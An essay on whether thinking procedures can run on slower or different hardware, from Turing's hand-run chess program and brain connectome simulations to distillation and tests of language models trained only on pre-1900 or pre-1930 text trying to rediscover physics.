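Komponisto allowed that the technique might run less efficiently on inferior hardware. But even if limited to programs of at most 100 bits, AIXItl would need about 40,000 years for each action. Newton found the binomial series in a winter, so he wasn't searching through all possible programs. Hutter's work shows that people can state a general method exactly, which many have doubted, but a method that finishes within a lifetime needs shortcuts that the formula doesn't contain.

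## Running the same procedure on slower hardware

In 1948 Turing and his friend David Champernowne wrote a chess program that no computer could yet run. Turing ran it himself, applying each rule and doing the sums with pencil and paper. He called a person who follows written instructions this way a "paper machine". Turing's running of the program is a fairly literal version of what komponisto imagined, a thinking procedure running on slower hardware.

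For each move, Turing's rules required him to do the following:

1. List every legal move for White and every reply by Black.
2. Follow a line further if it allows certain forcing moves, such as taking an undefended piece, until there are none left.
3. Add up the pieces on each side, counting a pawn as 1, a knight as 3, a bishop as 3½, a rook as 5 and a queen as 10, and divide White's total by Black's.
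4. Choose the move that leads to the highest ratio, assuming Black always picks the reply that is worst for White.
5. If several moves tie, compare positions. Pieces earn points for mobility and for being defended, and an exposed king loses points.

Turing divided the totals instead of subtracting them so that the program would exchange pieces when it was ahead. If White leads 41 to 36, the ratio is 1.14. Trading queens changes the totals to 31 and 26 and raises the ratio to 1.19.

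*Reconstructing Turing's "paper machine"* (Friedel and Kasparov, 2017) describes the program's games. It beat Champernowne's wife, a beginner, and in 1952 it lost to Turing's colleague Alick Glennie in 29 moves, after taking a pawn and exposing its queen. Estimates of how long Turing needed for each move range from fifteen minutes to more than half an hour. A modern computer needs less than five milliseconds, so it is at least 180,000 times faster. Kasparov played against a reconstruction of the program in 2012. ChessBase reports that he won in 16 moves, but he thought it could beat most amateurs with five seconds per move.

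The programmers who reconstructed Turing's procedure in 2004 couldn't reproduce the game against Glennie. Their version chose a different move in ten places, starting with the first. Turing had advanced the pawn in front of his king two squares, which earns 0.4 points, while a one-square advance earns 0.2. But the rules also subtract a penalty for the king's exposure, equal to the square root of the number of squares a queen could move to from the king's position. The penalty is 1.4 points after the longer advance and 1.0 after the shorter one, so the shorter advance scores 0.2 higher overall.

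Ken Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, wrote his own version and got most of the same differences. Donald Michie, who had worked with Turing during the war, told the programmers to look for the error in Turing's calculations, and he was probably right. Turing knew that the shorter advance was a strange opening move, and he seems to have dismissed it without calculating its score. Champernowne also admitted that they had been "a bit slapdash" because the arithmetic was so tedious.

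A clerk who had never played chess might have followed the program more faithfully than Turing did. His experiment therefore gives only qualified support for portability, because about a third of the moves depended partly on his own judgement or mistakes. Slow hardware can also be unreliable, and a long procedure gives it many chances to make errors.

### What imitation costs

Any general-purpose computer can imitate any other if it has enough memory. The imitating computer stores a description of how the other machine works and a record of what is in that machine's memory. It looks up what the other machine would do next, does the same thing using its own operations, updates the record and repeats. If the other machine can multiply and the imitating computer can only add, it can still work out 47 × 86 by adding up 86 copies of 47.

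When the two machines organise their memory in similar ways, a program runs slower on the second by at most a fixed factor, however long the program is. If each step of the first machine takes at most 50 steps on the second, a program of a million steps takes at most 50 million.

The slowdown can be much larger if the second machine has to search for its data. A Turing machine keeps its data on long tapes, and two facts that a program needs together may be far apart. In the worst case, the machine has to move along much of the tape for every step it imitates. *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space* (Williams, 2025) gives the standard results. A machine with two tapes can imitate one with many tapes in about t log t steps, where t is the original number of steps. Imitating a computer that can jump directly to any item in its memory may take about t² steps. For a program of a million steps,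 these come to roughly 20 million and a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors.

Turing thought that a disciplined person with pencil, paper and an eraser was also a universal machine in this sense. Such a person could therefore run a language model, which produces text one word-piece at a time. A fairly small model has 3.3 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. For each word-piece, it does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or about 6.6 billion steps. At one step per second, without sleep or mistakes, a person would need about 209 years to produce one word-piece and almost 21,000 years to produce an answer of 100 word-pieces.

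Many people could share the work, because most of the multiplications don't depend on each other. A million people could produce a word-piece in under two hours if passing the results around took no time. But someone would also have to write out the parameters, which would fill 6.6 million pages at 500 numbers to a page.

Training the model by hand would take far longer than using it that way. Training is usually estimated to take about six steps per parameter for every word-piece of text. Training on a trillion word-pieces would therefore take one person about 630 trillion years, or some 45,000 times the age of the universe. The training instructions are much shorter than the list of parameters they produce, so a learning method can be easy to write down even when nobody could carry it out by hand.

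How much komponisto concedes by saying "less efficiently" therefore depends on the hardware. Two people's brains don't differ in speed by a factor of a billion. Newton needed about 22 months to get from the binomial series to his tract of October 1666. Someone who started in the same winter and worked at one-sixth of his speed would have finished at the end of 1675, easily within a lifetime but a few weeks after Leibniz, and so too late to get the credit. With pencil and paper, a person can in principle run any program, but in practice only very small ones, such as Turing's. AIXI can't be run in practice even on a fast computer.

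### Half the memory and more steps

Several people in the 2010 discussion of komponisto's claim were more worried about memory than speed, because a person can only think about so much at once, and the limit varies from person to person. One commenter answered that people can use pencil and paper. The commenter argued that if a process finds a big insight using N bits of working memory, a similar process with only N/2 bits ought to find it too, as a series of smaller insights.

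The reply compared this to studying a four-megapixel photograph one pixel at a time. At one pixel per second, somebody could write down every colour in 46 days, but it is hard to see how they would ever hold the whole picture in their head. The first side answered that written instructions could let even this person work out whether the picture contained a face, though only by following rules mechanically. The same commenter doubted that Einstein had 100,000 times as much working memory as an ordinary person. If people could see and remember a sixteenth of the picture at a time, it would be easy to write instructions for finding a face. For example, they could look for a dark circle surrounded by a colour, because human vision does an enormous amount of processing automatically.

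Extra time provably can't always make up for missing memory. Suppose someone hears two eight-digit numbers, one after the other, and has to say whether they are the same. There are 100 million possible first numbers. A listener whose entire memory holds four digits has only 10,000 possible memory states, so many different numbers must produce the same state. However long this listener thinks, they will sometimes be unable to tell which of those numbers they heard. But if both numbers are on paper, a child can compare them digit by digit, remembering only one digit and its place.

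Rereading can't always make up for a lack of memory either. A 1965 theorem that Williams uses shows that giving a machine substantially more memory always lets it solve some problems that it couldn't solve before, however long it took and however often it reread the question. Memory here includes anything the machine writes on scrap paper.

In the other direction, Williams also proved that a computation of t steps can be carried out with about √(t log t) units of memory. For the previous fifty years, the best general method had needed about t/log t. For a million steps, his result reduces the memory needed from about 50,000 units to about 4,500, ignoring constant factors.

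His method divides the computation into blocks. A million steps make about 224 blocks of 4,470 steps each. During one block, the machine can reach only a few stretches of its tapes, so the result depends on just a few earlier blocks. The method can therefore start at the end and recompute earlier blocks as needed, instead of storing them all. The obvious way of doing this saves no memory, because it may have to keep a result for each of 224 stages, again about a million units in total.

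Williams avoided this by using a method that James Cook and Ian Mertz published in 2024. It stores new results in memory that is already in use, and later undoes the changes. A similar trick swaps the numbers in two memory cells without using a third. If the cells contain 5 and 3, adding the second number to the first gives 8 and 3, and the 5 can still be recovered by subtraction. Subtracting the second from the first and putting the answer in the second cell gives 8 and 5. Subtracting again, but putting the answer in the first cell, gives 3 and 5.

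Saving memory this way takes far more time. The work for each block grows roughly as 2 to the power of the block's length, and for a block of 4,470 steps that number has more than 1,300 digits. Williams leaves open whether a more reasonable tradeoff between time and memory is possible. His proof covers machines with tapes. It also works for computers that can jump around in their memory if the order of the jumps can easily be calculated in advance, but he doesn't know how to extend it to all such computers.

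The theorem supports the optimistic commenter less than one might expect. It sets an upper limit on how much memory a computation of a given length needs. Someone who thinks for a million steps while keeping only a few items in mind is already far below that limit, and the theorem doesn't show that they could manage with half as many.

Pencil and paper help much more. A universal Turing machine can carry out any computation with a small, fixed number of internal states, because it can keep everything else on its tape. So with enough paper, N/2 is sufficient whenever N is, as long as N/2 is enough to follow simple instructions. *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* makes a similar point about pen and paper, and adds that people can reduce the load by thinking in larger units, such as a strategy instead of a long series of chess moves, or a market instead of a mass of traders.

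But paper only helps people who know what to write on it. Newton noticed the rule behind his fractions after he stopped simplifying them, and he wasn't following a general instruction when he did that. A person who sees a pattern at a glance usually can't list the smaller steps that would lead someone else to it. If the brain's work is computable, the optimistic commenter is right that a series of smaller steps exists, but finding it may be harder than having the original insight.

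The point about free processing also counts somewhat against the optimist. Instructions for finding a face can leave part of the work to the reader's vision because most people's vision is much the same. But the instructions fail for people with prosopagnosia, whose vision doesn't do that part. If Newton's advantage was in some process that most brains perform less well, instructions that rely on it would leave out exactly what other people lack.

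### Following rules without understanding them

One commenter thought that a below-average thinker could, in principle, follow a written method for producing new ideas. Another objected that this would only be a version of the Chinese room. On this view, if a person carried out an AI's rules with pencil and paper, the AI would be doing the thinking, running extremely slowly.

The philosopher John Searle described the Chinese room thought experiment in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book written in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, follows the rules and passes out other characters, which Chinese speakers take for sensible answers. He still doesn't understand any Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough to produce understanding.

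The usual reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand. His critics think the man's head would then contain a second system that does understand, even though the man doesn't.

Komponisto's argument doesn't depend on who is right, since both sides agree that the man has not learned Chinese. Without the rule book, he is no better at it than before. The person who spends 209 years on one word-piece would likewise learn nothing about the text's subject. So running a procedure on a person's brain is different from giving that person the ability. Komponisto claimed only that inferior hardware could run Newton's algorithms, and many clerks who didn't know what they were calculating would satisfy that claim. Vassar wanted people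 to become better thinkers by reading Newton, which requires much more.

The first commenter replied that there is a lot of room between these extremes. Any rule that helps someone break down a problem or avoid a common error makes that person a little smarter, and no second mind is involved. A child who has learned long multiplication, for example, can use it in a shop, notice when an answer is far too large and teach it to a friend. It has few steps, and the child can connect them to things they already know about numbers. Nobody could do that with 6.6 billion steps. The length of a procedure therefore affects whether a person can absorb it as well as how long it takes to run, because the parts must be few enough and mean something on their own.

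### A fly's brain on other hardware

Turing's program was portable because it started as written rules. A brain doesn't come with written rules, but researchers have had some success in copying one by recording how its cells are connected, without first working out what its rules are.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) built a model of the fruit fly brain from a map of an adult fly's brain, with more than 125,000 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the connections between them. Each neuron in the model follows the same simple rule. It has a voltage that drifts back towards its resting level, and signals from other neurons push the voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses they arrive through. If the voltage reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a signal to the neurons it connects to and its voltage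 resets. With the values the model uses, a single signal has to arrive through about 160 synapses to make a resting neuron fire.

The model has only one adjustable number, the strength of a synapse. The other values come from earlier measurements and models. Switching on the simulated sugar-sensing neurons activated the motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This happened in every run with the real wiring, but in only one of 100 runs with shuffled connection strengths.

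They then tested the model on 106 types of neuron in living flies, using light to switch on one type at a time. The model predicted that 11 types would make the fly extend its proboscis, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent. But only 14 types had any effect, so always guessing "no" would have been right 87 percent of the time. It is more impressive that the model found 10 of those 14 with just one false alarm.

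Some of the model's failures have a plausible explanation. A neuron type called Phantom seems to make the fly extend its proboscis indirectly, by quieting a second neuron that would otherwise hold back a third. In the model, all neurons are silent until stimulated, so Phantom has nothing to quiet. The model also leaves out neuromodulators, chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons respond, and its connections never change, so it can't learn.

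Since the model is a list of numbers and a few rules, other researchers could move it to different machines. In *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*, Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) ran it on twelve of Intel's neuromorphic chips, which contain many small processors that send each other brief signals, much as neurons do. The table shows how long it took to simulate one second of brain activity.

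| Hardware | Tasting sugar | Every neuron firing 40 times a second |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary simulation software | 4.4 seconds | 14.0 seconds |
| Twelve neuromorphic chips | 0.054 seconds | 5.8 seconds |

The neuromorphic chips were 82 times faster when few neurons were active, but only 2.4 times faster when all were active. Most neurons fired at about the same average rate as in the original software, though some consistently fired too fast or too slow. To fit the model onto the chips, Wang and colleagues had capped the strongest connections and changed how the sugar signal entered the network, and they suspected that these simplifications caused the differences. When they added both simplifications to an ordinary simulation, it produced the same firing rates as the chips. The differences therefore came from changes to the procedure rather than from the hardware.

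In *FPGAFly*, Ye (2026) fitted an even larger model, of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, onto a single inexpensive chip. The model has 166,700 neurons and simulates a tenth of a second in 0.087 seconds on average, slightly faster than real time. To save memory, Ye shortened the record of each neuron's state from 41 bits to 24. Only 42 percent of the signals then exactly matched those from the 41-bit version. But the overall rhythm of activity was almost unchanged, and a simple formula that guessed handwritten digits from the activity of 554 neurons made the same 10,000 guesses as before.

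Whether this counts as the same procedure depends on what needs to stay the same. The digit test is a weak guide, because a copy can do well on a task while working very differently from the original. Ye also tried a cruder 24-bit format that suppressed almost two-thirds of the signals and severely distorted the activity. It changed 987 of the guesses, but accuracy rose slightly, from 86.9 to 87.8 percent.

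These models are good evidence that at least part of what a brain does can run on other hardware. They also show that this doesn't require a short or intelligible description. The researchers copied the wiring that produces the fly's feeding behavior, so nobody had to state its technique. The result is an explicit list of millions of connections, which nobody could follow as advice. The software works in steps of a ten-thousandth of a second, so someone doing the calculations by hand, at one neuron per second, would need more than 40 years to simulate one second of the fly's life.

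Copying Newton's brain in this way would have been far harder. Wang and colleagues put the human brain at about 10^15 synapses, 20 million times as many as the fly's. Storing their strengths alone would take about a million gigabytes. The fly models reproduce simple responses, such as feeding when there is sugar, that the animal's wiring makes possible from the start. Nobody has yet shown that a copy of an animal's brain retains something the animal learned during its life.

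### Knowledge tied to one machine

Geoffrey Hinton, who helped invent the methods behind modern neural networks, has given a reason to think that learned knowledge may not be portable to other hardware. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2022), he distinguished ordinary computing from what he called "mortal computation". An ordinary program is immortal in the sense that if one computer breaks, its owner can load the same numbers onto another. This works because engineers go to great trouble to make digital chips behave identically.

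Hinton suggested giving up the ability to run the same program on different hardware, to save energy and money. Cheap analogue hardware varies from one device to the next, and nobody knows its exact properties. A learning method could still adjust each device's connections until it worked well, making use of its quirks. But the resulting settings would be useful only on that device, because other devices would have different quirks. What the device had learned would therefore be lost when it failed.

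The engineer Adrian Thompson had found something similar by accident in the 1990s. He used random change and selection to design a circuit that could tell a low tone from a high one, on a reconfigurable chip similar to Ye's. The circuit worked, but it relied on parts that had no apparent connection to its output, and it worked less well when he moved it to another area of the same chip. Ye's model doesn't have this problem because it uses its chip in the ordinary digital way.

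Brains are probably much more like Thompson's circuit. No two have the same neurons in the same places, so the strength of one synapse in Newton's brain would mean nothing in anyone else's. Copying could still be possible in principle, since a simulation could include the quirks of the hardware as well as the settings, as the fly models partly do. But the technique would be much harder to separate from the brain, because some of what looks like hardware would have to go into the instructions.

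Mortal devices can teach each other. One device shows another how it responds to many examples, and the second adjusts itself until it responds in the same way. This is far slower than copying parameters. A model with 3.3 billion parameters of 16 bits each takes up about 53 billion bits, which a fast internet connection can transmit in a minute. In 2019 Christophe Coupé and his colleagues estimated that speech carries about 39 bits per second in a wide range of languages. At that rate, conveying the same amount would take 43 years of continuous talking.

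AI researchers use this kind of teaching, which they call distillation, to pass the abilities of large models to small ones. Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described a simple case in 2015. They trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, and it made 67 mistakes on 10,000 test images. A smaller network that learned from the same training images made 146. When the smaller network also learned to match the large one's responses, it made 74.

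The teacher's responses contain more information than the correct answers do. The teacher might give a particular 2 a small probability of being a 3 and a much smaller one of being a 7, and the student can learn something from this about what these digits look like. In another test, the researchers removed every 3 from the images used to teach the student. After one correction for how rarely it guessed 3, the student still recognised 98.6 percent of the 3s in the test, because it had learned what a 3 looks like from the teacher's responses to other digits.

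The smaller network is inferior hardware in komponisto's sense, and it performed almost as well as the large one. The comparison somewhat overstates how much the teacher helped, because the small network that learned alone had none of the usual protections against memorising its examples. But researchers have seen the same pattern on much harder tasks. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported teaching a model of 32 billion parameters with about 800,000 examples prepared using its far larger model, R1. The student solved 72.6 percent of the problems in a 2024 American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that trained extensively by trial and error, without R1's examples, solved 47 percent.

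Weaker hardware can therefore use methods that it is much less likely to find for itself. This gives some support to Vassar, who expected people to gain from watching Newton work, and it fits with ordinary students learning calculus every year. It supports komponisto less, because distillation passes on a skill without anyone stating it, and the student may arrive at the same answers by a different route from its teacher. Distillation also needs a teacher that already has the skill and can respond to thousands of examples, whereas Newton left some notebooks and a few letters.

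## Testing whether language models can rediscover past science

A language model learns by predicting text, so researchers could train one only on text written before a discovery and see whether it makes the same discovery. This is about as close as anyone can come to repeating Newton's case on a machine. Nobody seems to have tried it with calculus, and too little text from before 1665 may survive to train a useful model. Researchers have mostly chosen early twentieth-century physics instead.

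Telling a modern model to forget everything after a certain date would be much easier. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), a survey of this kind of research, warns that this doesn't reliably remove later knowledge, especially when a question is only indirectly related to it. For example, a modern model playing a physicist of 1904 might never mention Einstein but still treat moving clocks the way he did.

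### The Einstein Test

In 2026 Hassabis suggested training a model on what people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could find general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. In May of that year David Benrimoh, David Harel and three colleagues proposed a broader version, which they called the Einstein Test. It works like this:

1. Developers submit the design of their system and the procedure for training it.
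2. Experts choose a historical breakthrough that the developers don't know in advance. They collect what people knew before it and leave out everything later.
3. The system learns only from this material. The testers tell it what problem scientists were facing, such as the puzzling behaviour of light.
4. The system can ask for the results of experiments that were possible at the time.
5. It passes if its answer is formally equivalent to the historical theory, or better. It fails if it gives up or insists on a wrong answer.

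The developers can't tailor a system to one breakthrough because they don't know which to expect. Passing several such tests would be good evidence of generality, though the proposal leaves open how many a system should pass. The third step is the most delicate because telling the system which problem matters may give away part of the discovery. Benrimoh and his colleagues recognise this danger, but a system given no guidance might work on something else.

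Hassabis's 1911 cutoff makes his test easier than it sounds. In *LLMs can't jump*, Tom Zahavy (2026) traces general relativity to 1907, when Einstein realized that a person falling freely from a roof would feel no gravity. Einstein published the idea that year, so a model with a 1911 cutoff could learn this starting point from its training data. It would still have to find the right mathematics, which took Einstein until November 1915.

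### Models trained only on old text

Michael Hla trained GPT-1900, a model with 3.3 billion parameters, from scratch on about 22 billion word-pieces of text from before 1900. He gave it four problems from the physics that led to quantum theory and relativity, along with relevant observations. Its reasoning was generally poor, but some of its answers contained correct ideas, including that light consists of definite quantities of energy and that gravity and acceleration are equivalent within a small region.

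Hla had doubts about these results. He used modern language models in the later stages of training and to score the answers, so some modern physics may have reached GPT-1900 indirectly. The scoring model may also have given vague answers credit for ideas they didn't contain. His prompts also pointed at the faulty assumption. Asking whether the energy of light must really be continuous, for example, allows only two answers and hints at the right one.

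*Introducing talkie* (2026) describes a larger model, Talkie-1930, with 13 billion parameters. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford trained it on 260 billion word-pieces of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals and patents. Hassabis's test wouldn't work on Talkie, because general relativity was already famous by then, but they tested whether it can learn something that didn't exist in 1930.

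Researchers showed Talkie a few short programs in Python, a programming language from 1991, and asked it to write new ones. Boing Boing's *Researchers built a language model that thinks it's still 1930* (2026) describes one task, in which Talkie was given a program that encodes messages by moving each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of five, "cat" becomes "hfy". Talkie successfully wrote the decoding program, which needs only one change, from adding five to subtracting five. This is a tiny step, but no book from 1930 contained the program, and the task depends on seeing that one operation undoes another.

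Levine and colleagues also measured how much probability Talkie gave to the wording of nearly 5,000 descriptions of historical events. According to The Decoder's article about Talkie, this probability fell sharply for events after 1930, was lowest for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. But Talkie had learned some information about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the United Nations. Such leaks are hard to prevent, because an old book may have a new preface, or a library may record the wrong date.

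The conversational version has a second source of modern knowledge. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Introducing talkie*, notes that talkie's developers used one of Anthropic's Claude models to judge its answers and another to hold practice conversations with it. After this training, a smaller version wrote in lists, like a modern website.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a systematic check for leaks of later text into the training data of TypewriterLM and similar models. The researchers prepared questions about 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model correctly answers a question about an event after its cutoff, it has probably seen later text. This check can catch a model that has read about the Second World War, but it is less useful for ruling out a single paragraph on relativity in a later edition of an old textbook, which might be all a model needs to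 appear to rediscover the theory.

### Too little text and too little computing

Even without any leaks, these models would be poor candidates for the Einstein Test because they are so small. At six steps per parameter for each word-piece, GPT-1900's main training took about 4 × 10^20 steps, and Talkie's took about 2 × 10^22. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 and got only 29 percent of two-digit multiplications right. A model with less training than that should not be expected to derive relativity, so its failure would be almost no evidence of what the same learning method could do with more text and computing power.

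*GPT-1905*, by Hla (writing as mhla), describes a model related to GPT-1900 that he trained on about 40 billion word-pieces of text from before 1905. The model can process only 2,048 word-pieces at a time, or perhaps 1,500 words, including the question and its own reasoning. Einstein's first paper on relativity is several times longer than this limit.

Researchers can fairly easily buy more computing power, but they can't produce more text from before 1905. Libraries still have books to scan, but machine transcription makes the text less useful for training. In the Talkie team's experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions performed 30 percent as well as one trained on human transcriptions with the same amount of computing. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to 70 percent. The models also learned mainly from English text, while Planck and Einstein published their most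 important work of the period in German.

The mixture of facts in the training data matters as well as the amount. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained models on facts about materials and genes, varying how many of the facts appeared exactly once. They tested whether the models could produce results from after their cutoff dates. Models made more discoveries when more of the facts in their training data appeared only once.

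There is a statistical reason to expect this. If 200 of the 1,000 statements in a sample appear only once, the chance that the next statement will be new is about 20 percent. A well-calibrated model trained on that sample should therefore give about 20 percent of its probability to statements it has never seen. Some of these statements are false, so a model that discovers more also produces more falsehoods. If half of its plausible guesses are true, it produces one falsehood for every discovery.

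These experiments separate data from method better than the historical models do, because changing the data alone changed the number of discoveries. But the discoveries were items such as chemical formulas with required properties, so the experiments don't show that the right mixture of facts would be enough to produce a new theory of gravity.

### Disguised problems

Researchers can test much stronger models if they disguise an old problem well enough. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrote landmark discoveries as puzzles without the field's technical terms. In *Can LLMs accelerate science?*, the computer scientist Pavel Panchekha instead disguised the data to see whether ChatGPT Pro could find Kepler's first law, that planets move in ellipses.

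Panchekha simulated a planet like the Earth and another like Mars, and recorded 30 years of observations from the first planet, including the positions of the Sun, the other planet and a star like Polaris. This gave him about 15,000 measurements, many times more than Kepler had and about ten times as precise as Kepler's. He removed the labels and told ChatGPT that the numbers came from three probes in a "nanocircuit" experiment, and that the underlying model was extremely simple and almost geometrical.

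ChatGPT worked for 67 minutes. It considered moving triangles and then circles, and broke the data down into regular waves. When these didn't quite fit, it added more waves, much as ancient astronomers added circles to circles. Eventually it tried combining points on two circles, which amounts to a Sun-centred model with one circle for each planet's orbit. It never replaced the circles with ellipses, and its final report said little about the Mars-like planet.

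ChatGPT noticed that this planet's readings repeated about every 2.1 years, which is the time between Mars's close approaches to the Earth. Panchekha takes this for the length of Mars's orbit, which is actually about 1.9 years, and thinks ChatGPT was very close to Kepler's key insight of comparing observations made one orbit apart. ChatGPT may therefore have been further from Kepler's method than Panchekha thought.

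Panchekha also wondered whether he had made the task too hard by hiding that the measurements were angles on a sphere. Kepler knew he was looking at the sky and knew about Copernicus's Sun-centred system. The disguise hid both facts from ChatGPT, which made its task harder than Kepler's in that respect, although its data were much better. When Panchekha told it the answer, it spent another 41 minutes checking and agreed that the data supported two ellipses, but it still couldn't fully work out how the ellipses produced the measurements.

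He doesn't say which version of ChatGPT Pro he used. His post mentions GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, so the model probably dates from late 2025 or early 2026. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 and GPT-6.2. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with either, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) reports an experiment that gave a model with 20 billion parameters the same problems with and without a disguise. The model had to decide which of two theories was a "reinterpretation", one that makes the same predictions with less structure. One problem compared Einstein's relativity with Hendrik Lorentz's theory, which needed an undetectable substance called the aether. The model answered each question 12 times in each version, and guessing would be right half the time.

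| Choice | With names | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or ordinary twinned crystals | 100% | 50% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% |
| Two invented cases | 83% | 25% |
| All five | 87% | 48% |

The researchers concluded that the model behaved as though it was recalling the history rather than judging the theories. Relativity fits this explanation, because its formulas contain the expression (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever the symbols are called. The invented cases fit it less well, because the model did far better when given their names, even though their history couldn't have been in its training data. Perhaps meaningful names help a model reason, as they help people, in which case disguising the names does more than stop the model from recalling the answer.

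Five cases are also a small sample, and 12 answers to the same question aren't 12 independent tests. The result gives good reason to distrust rediscoveries of famous theories under their own names, but it can't show what a larger model would do, let alone what the training method can produce. The researchers also surveyed fourteen automated discovery systems, including BACON, and found none that performs this kind of reinterpretation.

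### New problems

Another way to prevent recall is to test models on discoveries they can't have been trained on. In 2025 Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested using a recent discovery to check whether a model starts to generate the right questions. He wanted to measure whether a model's output challenges its training data, which earns no credit on ordinary exams.

He-Yueya, Singh and Gao (2026), in *GIANTS*, tested a more limited skill. They gave models the earlier papers that a scientific paper built on, and asked for the later paper's main insight. They collected 17,000 examples from eight fields and used them to train a small model. A separate program that predicts citations rated the trained model's ideas above the original model's 68 percent of the time. But predicted citations are a weak test of whether an idea is true, and the models didn't have to find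 the papers to combine.

Researchers can also invent the science themselves. ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) describes a system called Albert, which the British research funding agency tested in five simulated worlds. Each world had about five hidden rules that differed from the laws of the real one. Albert used simulated instruments and followed a fixed routine:

1. Make some initial observations.
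2. Propose several hypotheses and an experiment to test each one.
3. Choose the most useful experiment and carry it out.
4. Go back to the second step, unless the theory seems complete or 24 hours have passed.

This routine is explicit and fairly general, since ARIA used it in chemistry, genetics and physics, but its results depended heavily on which language model carried it out. In the chemistry world, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found all five rules and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found two. In a world about cause and effect, Gemini found every rule and GPT-5.5 missed one. Neither found more than three of the five rules in physics, ecology or genetics. These figures are the best of three attempts, so a typical attempt probably found fewer rules.

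ARIA reports a large improvement over about six months of new models. Most of the gain presumably came from the models, since the tools and scoring stayed the same. Albert's routine can be written in a few lines, as komponisto might have hoped, but much of the skill lies in the models' parameters, which nobody knows how to turn into advice.

A second experiment tested advice more directly. Albert had to mix 40 ingredients to make the best material it could in few experiments. In some versions, it could keep notes on good strategies for later attempts, but not the answers. In others, it could write its own programs. ARIA found surprisingly little automatic benefit from either. Better notes might have helped more, but this is some evidence that a successful problem solver can't easily pass on its success as general advice.

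### The jump to new principles

Zahavy, who works at Google DeepMind, thinks current language models lack something they would need to pass the Einstein Test. He starts from the American philosopher Charles Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning, which Peirce illustrated with a bag of beans. Deduction applies a rule, so if all the beans in the bag are white, a bean from the bag must be white. Induction finds a rule, as when someone takes out many beans, sees only white ones, and concludes that all the beans in the bag are white. Abduction guesses an explanation, as when someone sees white beans on the table and supposes that they came from the bag.

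Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and increasingly good at deduction, but that Einstein needed abduction, which means guessing an explanation. In science, the guess may be an entirely new principle. Newton's theory of gravity agreed with almost every measurement, and astronomers had attributed the one known exception, a small drift in Mercury's orbit, to an undiscovered planet. A program that looked for the best fit to the data would have had little reason to replace Newton's theory. Deduction couldn't supply a replacement either, because it only works out what existing principles imply.

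According to Zahavy, Einstein found the new principle by imagining what a person would feel in a lift accelerating through empty space. Objects released in the lift would all seem to fall at the same rate, as they do on Earth, so he guessed that gravity and acceleration were the same phenomenon. A language model has no experience of falling, so Zahavy proposes training AI systems in realistic simulated worlds where they can act and see what happens.

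Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly have done much of the remaining work. In 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann had nearly the right equations but rejected them, because they wrongly believed the equations disagreed with Newton's for weak gravity. The mistake delayed them by about two years. Zahavy thinks an AI system could find an error like this by trying different combinations of assumptions.

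Several people have replied that a physical sense of falling isn't necessary. Yong Zheng-Xin pointed to a later derivation by Richard Feynman, which *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (Balani and Panda, 2026) summarises. The derivation starts from special relativity and quantum theory, treats gravity as the effect of a particle, and reaches Einstein's equations mostly by deduction. This shows that there is more than one route to the equations, but Feynman already knew the result he was aiming for, and he used physics that nobody had in 1915.

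Michael Farmer argues in *Abduction Without a Body?* (2026) that some abduction consists of recognising that two separately developed ideas describe the same thing. A good diagram or notation may be enough to reveal this. Einstein's equivalence principle might be an example. Physicists already knew that the mass that resists a push and the mass that gravity acts on were equal to within about one part in a billion, and a system that works only with symbols could search for an explanation. Farmer proposes a way to build such a system, but he doesn't claim that current models are creative in this way.

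Balani and Panda's counterexample is Planck's 1900 work. They say Planck introduced fixed units of energy because existing theory predicted that a hot object would give off infinite energy, a contradiction he could find on paper. Historians doubt that this was his main reason, since he was also trying to explain a formula that fitted new measurements. But neither motive required him to imagine a bodily sensation.

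They then propose a different obstacle. A language model uses the same energy whether its answer is true or false, so no physical pressure forces it to give up a bad principle. This argument is less convincing, because a program can discard a hypothesis when an experiment contradicts it, regardless of how much energy it uses. During training, a model's errors also directly change its parameters.

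Particle physics offers better examples of principles that came from a conflict within a theory. *Null Controls* describes how physicists proposed the charm quark to make certain unwanted reactions cancel out, and only later found it in experiments. Zahavy accepts that an AI system might notice such a conflict, but thinks choosing the principle to resolve it is a further step. That seems right, though it doesn't follow that the step requires a body. GPT-1900's remark about gravity and acceleration can't settle the matter, because Hla's prompts had already pointed towards the faulty assumption.

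Zahavy limits his proposed remedy to the physical sciences, so the theorems that AI systems proved in 2026 don't directly contradict him. He believes mathematics needs jumps too, but that mathematicians explore an abstract landscape instead of a physical one. In the case of calculus, thinking about motion clearly helped Newton, but Leibniz reached the same relation between slopes and areas from differences between numbers.

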